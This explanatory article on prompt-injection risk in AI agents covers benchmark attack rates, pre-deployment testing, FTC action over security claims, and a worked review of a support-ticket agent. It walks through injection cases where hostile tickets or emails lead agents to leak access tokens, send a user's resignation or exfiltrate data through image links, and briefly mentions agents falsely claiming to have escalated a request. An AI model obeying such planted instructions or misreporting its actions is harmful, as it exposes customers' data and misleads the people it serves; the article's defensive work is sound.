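Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote in July that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully", and was more excited about this than about any of its benchmark scores. His wording fits the evidence well, but the headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* goes further than the data allow. The article reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were independent, the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 2.3%.

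#### How the newest benchmark works

Gray Swan built the benchmark in Anthropic's September system card from 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. They cover 37 scenarios. The results for 15 attempts were:

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | 9.2% |

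Fable 5.1's average combines settings with different results. The attack success rate was 0.0% for ordinary tool use and 0.3% for coding, but 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The coding result also partly reflects another model, because Anthropic's safety filters passed about half of the coding runs to the older Opus 4.8. The success rate was about the same whichever model answered.

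In July, Anthropic reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark, compared with 4.8% in September. Gray Swan's newer attacks probably explain much of the increase. For the September test, Anthropic also turned on the filters that pass requests to older models, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A published rate can go out of date in weeks even if the model stays the same.

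Anthropic leaves out models that participants in the competitions had targeted, because attackers tailor their attacks to those models, which usually score worse. This makes the ranking of the remaining models fairer, but every rate in it describes a model before attackers have had time to study it. Attackers will have that time when a company deploys the model for a year.

#### Why a low rate may not be enough

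An attacker can reuse any attack that works. Anthropic points out that someone could send the same hostile email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Even if only one wording in a thousand fools a model, an attacker who finds it can use it against many companies until the developer responds.

Better resistance to attacks makes some low-stakes deployments reasonable that were not in 2025. It is a weaker reason to relax limits on actions where one successful attack can cost more than the agent saves in a year.

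### Testing an agent before deployment

Most companies can't test a model as thoroughly as its developer. OpenAI trained an automated attacker that proposes an injection, watches a simulation of how the agent would reason and respond, and then tries again. VentureBeat reports that this attacker found methods that human testers had missed. In one test, a hostile email made an agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

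But a deployer can test its own limits more easily than OpenAI can, because it knows what they should be. A useful test has two parts, starting with the limits in ordinary code:

1. Assume that the model has already given in. A test program uses the agent's credentials to request actions that the agent should never take, such as a refund above the cap or a message to an unknown address. The company's code should refuse every one. This needs no attack text, and the answer doesn't depend on the model.
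2. Choose harmful outcomes for the full agent, such as a changed record or a leaked test file. Give the test copy of the agent the same tools, permissions and safeguards as the real one, but fake data and accounts.
3. Write scenarios for each source of outside text on the map, and make them differ from one another as much as possible.
4. Give human testers a full description of the defences and time to revise their attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend this, and also advise developers to try to break their own defences.
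5. Decide whether an attack succeeded by checking the records and messages themselves. A model used as a judge can make mistakes or fall for the attack too.
6. Run ordinary tasks with the defences on and off, and count the failures and false alarms.

A failure in the first step is more serious than a few successful injections in the fourth, because code that accepts a forbidden refund lets anyone who fools the model take the money. The company can tolerate a model that sometimes attempts forbidden refunds if the code blocks them. The company should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model, a tool or a permission, and add new attacks as researchers publish them.

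### Deceptive claims and consumer law

A company that exaggerates its product's security may also break the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) told the Senate that its mandate is to protect Americans from "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". That mandate covers claims about AI.

In November 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It alleged that Evolv had advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to Inside Global Tech, the FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act and accused Evolv of making "false or unsupported claims". Under that wording, the FTC can act against a seller for making a claim without evidence, even if nobody has shown the claim to be false.

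According to the FTC, Evolv also advertised that schools would need fewer staff than with metal detectors and could cut labour costs by 70%. A school that trusts the scanner may remove its guards, which is the same kind of harm as removing the refund limit. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

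The proposed settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, their effect on labour costs or the results of any testing. It also lets certain schools cancel their contracts. The claims against Evolv were allegations that it agreed to settle, and the FTC's *Evolv Technologies* page still lists the case as pending.

The case concerned a physical scanner, so it doesn't settle how the FTC would treat a claim about prompt injection. The restriction on test results is the part that carries over most naturally to agents. For example, a vendor might build an agent on Opus 5 and advertise a "0% attack success rate" because of the Trajectory Labs test. The test did produce that figure, but it covered Claude Code with a particular browser connection, so the result doesn't describe the vendor's agent, which has other tools and permissions.

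The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry covers misleading claims about product safety, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also wants some of the companies' marketing materials.

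A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company has deceived anyone. In response, a company may have to produce the tests behind its advertising, along with any less favorable internal results. Staff remarks on social media could also be awkward if they go beyond what the published tests support.

### Reading and writing a security claim

A buyer or reviewer can ask these questions about any claim:

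1. Which product and version did the testers use, and with which tools, permissions and safeguards?
2. What counted as a successful attack?
3. Did the attackers know about the defences, and could they revise their attacks?
4. Does the rate count single attempts or scenarios, and how many tries did each scenario allow?
5. How many different scenarios were there, and what is the upper bound on the success rate?
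6. Which sources of outside text did the testers leave out?
7. Who paid for the test, and can anyone else repeat it?
8. How many ordinary tasks failed because of the defences, and how many alerts were false?
9. What could an attacker do after one success?

If the vendor can't answer the last question, the buyer should assume the attacker can use every tool the agent has. Even good answers to the other eight questions don't justify removing a limit on an action the company can't undo.

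A good claim answers most of these questions before anyone asks. The software company might describe its bug-fixing agent like this, with invented figures:

> In November 2026, we paid an outside firm to test configuration 31 of our bug-fixing agent with its normal tools and permissions. The testers knew how the agent's defences work. They could write anything in an error report and had 20 attempts at each of 150 scenarios. In three scenarios (2%), they got the agent to change code unrelated to the bug. For similar scenarios and testers, the 95% confidence interval for this rate is 0.4% to 5.7%. No data left the system, because ordinary code blocks the agent's network access. The testers did not try attacks through third-party software packages, and new kinds of attack may succeed more often. The agent fixed 61% of ordinary bugs with its defences on and 66% with them off. We recommend keeping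 human approval on for every release. We will repeat this test whenever we change the agent's model, tools or permissions.

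## A worked review of a support-ticket agent

In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis showed how a support ticket could expose a company's private data. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the demonstration. A developer connects Cursor, a coding tool with an agent, to a database hosted by Supabase and asks the agent to list the latest tickets. An attacker has written one of them, with instructions to copy a table of private access tokens into the ticket as a new message. The agent does so, and the attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

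The database had row-level security, rules that limit which rows each account may see. But the agent connected through the service role, an account those rules don't apply to.

A Supabase engineer responded on the forum Hacker News that the company had started wrapping query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, and that the published attacks then stopped working. By September the company was more cautious. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) acknowledges that the warnings and experimental detectors reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and tells customers never to connect agents directly to production data.

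Supabase also disputes part of the story, saying that no customer has reported a leak through MCP. That is consistent with the evidence, since General Analysis described a demonstration, not a theft. Supabase adds that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but concedes that the server was running with higher privilege in this case. The demonstration still worked because the row-level security rules didn't restrict the account that the agent used.

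Other support systems have had the same weakness. In June 2025, Cato Networks (2025), which sells controls for AI tools, demonstrated an attack on Atlassian's Jira Service Management. Instructions in a stranger's ticket ran with an employee's privileges, and the stranger received the data through the ticket. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found ways to use public forms to steal company data from agents built with Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches.

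An attacker may not need a hostile ticket. In the ticket-triage scenario described earlier, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies, the attacker got in through another supplier's scheduling component. A reviewer who considered only what a ticket could contain would miss that route. Limits on the credential cover both routes because they apply no matter who misuses it.

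### The deployment

The deployment in this review is invented, and so are all its numbers. An online shop built an agent for its own support desk and now sells it to other shops. A reviewer finds that:

- The agent reads 8,000 tickets a month from a public form that doesn't require a login.
- One service account can read all 50,000 customer records, refund any order and email any address.
- A reading step writes a free-text summary of each ticket for an acting step, which uses that account.
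- The company logs only the agent's replies to customers.
- The sales page says that the agent is immune to prompt injection.

### How the faults compound

Suppose a ticket tells the agent to email every customer's details to an outside address. The reading step includes this request in its summary, which may be correct, since its job is to report what the ticket asks for. The acting step then treats the summary as its task. The service account can open every record and the email tool accepts any recipient, so the data leaves the company. The log records only a polite reply to a customer.

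The model's mistake would have done much less harm if the account had been able to open only the sender's record, because the attacker would then have received their own details. Restricting the email tool would have helped less, because the agent could still have put the data in its reply, much as the agents in the Supabase and Jira demonstrations put data in the ticket.

The last two faults make the damage spread. Because nobody can see what the agent did, the attacker can send the same ticket again next month. A shop that believes the sales page may connect its own customer database and decide it doesn't need approvals.

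### Calculating the exposure

Suppose 20 of the 8,000 monthly tickets are hostile, and each has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a month is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 18.2%

If one success exposes all 50,000 records, the expected exposure is 0.182 × 50,000, or about 9,100 records a month. This is an average over many months, and in any one month either all 50,000 records are exposed or none are.

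Suppose the company buys a detector that cuts the success rate to 0.1%. The monthly chance of a successful attack falls to about 2.0% and the expected exposure to about 990 records. This is a large improvement, but a successful attack still exposes 50,000 records.

The company could instead bind record access to the ticket's authenticated customer, so that each run can open only the record of the person who logged in and filed the ticket. Other customers' records are then out of reach at any success rate. The table adds a third rate, the 3.77% from OpenAI's tests of indirect injections on GPT-5.6 Sol:

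| Success rate per hostile ticket | At least one success in a month | At least one success in a year | Expected records exposed per month | Other customers' records exposed after binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 21% | 990 | 0 |
| 1% | 18.2% | 91% | 9,100 | 0 |
| 3.77% | 54% | Over 99.9% | 26,800 | 0 |

The success rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. If all 20 attackers copied the same wording, their tickets would mostly succeed or fail together, and the monthly chance could be much closer to 1% than to 18%. But an attacker who finds a wording that works will keep using it.

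The rate also depends on what the attacker wants. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that optimised direct attacks on customer-service agents achieved financial fraud 95% of the time with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. Those models are no longer the newest, and few people who file tickets will put as much work into an attack. The result is still a concern for shops because an agent uses the same refund tool for honest and dishonest requests, and can't tell them apart without checking the details against the refund policy.

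Binding is useful partly because the company doesn't need to know how often attacks succeed. With a detector, by contrast, attackers who adapt could push that rate back up to 1% or more.

### What to fix first

The company should start with the changes that remove the most damage for the least work. Some take less than a day.

#### The first day

The company should take the word "immune" off the sales page immediately, since this costs nothing and other shops may be relying on the claim. It should also stop the agent from opening customer records until binding is ready. If binding takes two weeks, about ten hostile tickets would arrive in that time at the assumed rates, and leaving the agent's access on would give a 9.6% chance that at least one succeeds. Until then, staff can look up orders themselves while the agent goes on answering general questions.

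Next, the company restricts the email tool to the address on the customer's account and sets refund limits in the payment system. The agent may refund up to $50 per order without approval, and up to $500 a day in total. Refunds can go only to the card used for the order.

The company then replaces the service account's key. Because it logged only replies, it can't rule out an earlier theft. Its email and payment providers probably keep their own records, so staff should search those for unusual refunds and for messages to addresses that don't belong to customers. The program that runs the agent should also start saving every tool call, even if the full audit record comes later.

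#### Binding access to the customer

The most valuable repair is to limit each run to one customer's record, though this can go wrong in several ways. When a customer logs in, the login system issues a signed token containing their customer number. Ordinary code, not the model, attaches that number to the ticket and starts the run with a credential that can open only the matching record.

Salesforce (2025) describes a version of this for its own agents, in which a verification step stores the customer's ID in a variable that the developer can use to filter what the agent may do. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* tells developers to sort actions into public ones, which anyone may use, and private ones, which need at least a verified user. The shop can divide its tools the same way, so a visitor who hasn't logged in can ask about opening hours but not about an order.

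Typing an email address into the form doesn't prove who someone is. destinationCRM's *AI in CRM* reports AppOmni research on systems that identified people by an email address and a shared key that never changed. Someone who had both could pose as a supervisor without a password. If the shop accepted an email address alone, binding would give an attacker the victim's record, and the attacker wouldn't have to fool the model.

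The database also has to enforce the restriction. In the Supabase demonstration, good row rules had no effect on the agent because its account was exempt from them. The shop should replace the old account with one that the rules cover. It should also replace the tool that runs any query with a few fixed functions, such as one that fetches the status of the current customer's orders. In its current documentation, Supabase tells developers not to give customers its MCP server, because the server works with a developer's permissions, and letting an agent take instructions from public tickets comes close to doing that.

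A support desk has to look at real orders, so Supabase's main advice to keep agents away from production data doesn't suit it. Binding is a reasonable substitute because the agent can then access only one real record.

#### Separating reading from acting

Once access is restricted, the company can replace the free-text summary with fixed fields for the category, priority and order number, and check them with ordinary code as described earlier. A commenter in the 2025 forum discussion of the Supabase case suggested a similar design, in which one model reads tickets, another queries the database, and code between them enforces the rules.

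This change comes after binding access because it takes more work and protects less on its own. A mistake in the schema could again expose all 50,000 records if the acting step kept the old account, but only one record if access is already bound.

The two steps also need separate accounts. The reading step needs no access to orders or payments. A third step, which has no tools, writes the reply from the ticket and the customer's own order data, and ordinary code sends it.

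#### Refund rules, approvals and records

The refund limits in the payment system are crude, so the company now adds rules for individual orders. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a product that enforces such rules outside the model. Every tool call passes through a gateway, which refuses any call that no rule permits. One example rule blocks refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The customer's details can come from the login token, which the model can't alter.

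The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it, which is another reason to cancel the old key. AWS designed the rule language, Cedar, without stateful operations, so a rule can compare one refund with a limit, but other code has to track the daily total.

Refunds above either limit go to a staff member, along with the order, the amount and the card. The company also completes the audit record so an investigator can trace each refund to its ticket.

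A detector comes last. It may still reduce false refunds and embarrassing replies, but it adds false alarms, and preventing the most serious losses no longer depends on it.

### What one successful attack can do

| The attacker's aim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | All 50,000 | The record of the customer who logged in |
| Send data out | An email to any address | A reply to the address on that customer's account |
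| Take money | A refund of any size on any order | Up to $50 on that customer's own order, paid to the original card |
| Direct the acting step | Anything that a summary can express | A permitted category and priority, and one of the customer's own orders |
| Avoid discovery | The log shows a normal reply | The record links each action to the ticket |

The after column assumes that the customer's account is secure. Someone who steals a customer's password can read that customer's record through the agent, but could also read it on the shop's website.

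### What remains possible

A customer can still get a false value through. If they falsely claim that a $40 lamp arrived broken, the reading step may mark it as faulty and the code may issue a refund. The 1% rate doesn't apply here, because the customer needs only a believable lie, which might fool a person too. If all 20 hostile tickets led to the maximum refund, the shop would lose $1,000 a month.

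The daily limit creates a smaller problem. Ten false claims of $50 would use it up, and every genuine refund for the rest of the day would have to wait for a person. Limiting each customer to one automatic refund a month would make this attack harder, since an attacker would need ten accounts with real orders.

The reply step can also make promises that the shop won't keep. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a ticket where the customer claims in a comment that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. In another task, an agent might promise a refund far above its limit, or falsely claim to have passed the request to the finance team. Payment caps don't prevent either statement. The shop can reduce the risk by having code write any sentence about money from the payment record, but a model still writes the rest of the reply.

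Customers may also paste in text from someone else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attacker who tricks a customer into giving a support chatbot a hostile prompt. The chatbot looks up the customer's own data and puts it in the address of a link or an image, which sends it to the attacker. Binding doesn't stop this, because the run has the customer's legitimate access. The shop's code should remove images from replies and allow links only to the shop's own pages. If that filter failed and all 20 hostile tickets used this attack, a 1% success rate would expose an average of 0.2 records a month.

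The same paper mentions customers who get a chatbot to say something absurd and publish the screenshot. The redesign does little to prevent this, although a customer can no longer use what the chatbot says to get a refund of any size.

### What the shop gives up

Staff must again handle tickets from customers who can't log in or who are writing on behalf of a relative. If there are 400 of these tickets a month and each takes six minutes, that is 40 hours of work. The agent also can't email a courier about a lost parcel or detect that 30 customers have reported the same fault. A separate program could count faults by product from the fixed fields, without opening anyone's record.

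Suppose the shop receives 600 valid refund requests a month. Of these, 400 are for $50 or less and average $30, so they use about $400 of the $500 daily limit. The other 200 need approval, which takes nearly seven hours a month at two minutes each.

The six agencies advise going further and using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Sorting tickets probably meets that standard, but reading customer records and paying refunds arguably don't. Having staff approve all 600 refunds would take 20 hours a month, 13 more than the redesign requires. A shop that already loses money to false claims might find the extra time worthwhile.

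Enforcing the refund rules in code may have little effect on how many tasks the agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested rules enforced in code on simulated customer-service tasks with long policies on cancellations, refunds and payments. In the runs where the code refused at least one call, the agents followed the policy better and still completed their tasks about as often. That result covers blocking calls that broke the policy, but not removing useful features altogether, such as emailing couriers.

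### Tests before launch

The first six tests below check the limits in ordinary code, using the agent's own credentials, so a single failure should delay the launch:

1. Request another customer's record, both through the agent's functions and directly from the database. Both requests should fail, and so should any request with the old key.
2. File a ticket with another customer's email address, then one with only their name. Neither should open an account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts access with only a name as an authentication bypass.
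3. Request refunds of $50 and $50.01. The code should allow the first and send the second to a person.
4. Request a refund larger than the customer paid, a second refund on the same order, and a refund to a different card.
5. Send several refund requests at the same moment when only $50 of the daily limit is left. If each check reads the total before the others update it, the agent could exceed the limit.
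6. Put an outside link and an image in a draft reply, and check that the code removes both.
7. File tickets with false claims of authority, emotional appeals and threats to complain. The agent should neither make an exception nor promise one.
8. Give an investigator one test refund and ask them to find the ticket behind it, using only the audit record.

The exact amounts in the third test matter. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out to allow refunds of $500 or less, but its example rule requires an amount below 500, so the rule would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Testing a $750 refund, as sample code from AWS does, wouldn't reveal the mistake. This error only inconveniences a customer, but a similar error that allowed refunds the shop meant to refuse would cost it money.

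Human testers should then attack the whole agent, using enough different scenarios to support any rate the company wants to publish. Someone other than the builder should also write a set of ordinary tickets covering every branch of the refund policy. In an example from *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a coding agent built a customer-service agent that passed all ten of its builder's checks but failed about two-fifths of a separate set of tests, on parts of the policy that those checks did not cover. When the policy forbids a refund, a polite refusal should count as a pass, or the shop will reward an agent that gives in.

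The shop should repeat the tests whenever it edits a rule. AWS gives an example in which adding a condition to an exception looks stricter but lets more orders through. AWS's software can compare the old and new rules and report the actions for which the new rules are more permissive.

### What the sales page may say

Even if every test passes, the company can't go back to "immune". It can describe the limits that its code enforces, because anyone can check those without estimating how often a model fails. For example:

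> Text in a ticket can mislead our agent. Each run can open only the record of the customer who logged in and filed the ticket. Without staff approval, the agent can refund at most $50 per order and $500 a day. A dishonest customer may still get a refund within those limits, and the agent may sometimes give a wrong answer.

The company should add an attack success rate only once it has a test to support it. It also has to tell buyers that whether the second sentence is true depends on how they install the agent. A shop gets that protection if it connects the agent to its own login system, but not if it gives the agent a key to its whole customer database.
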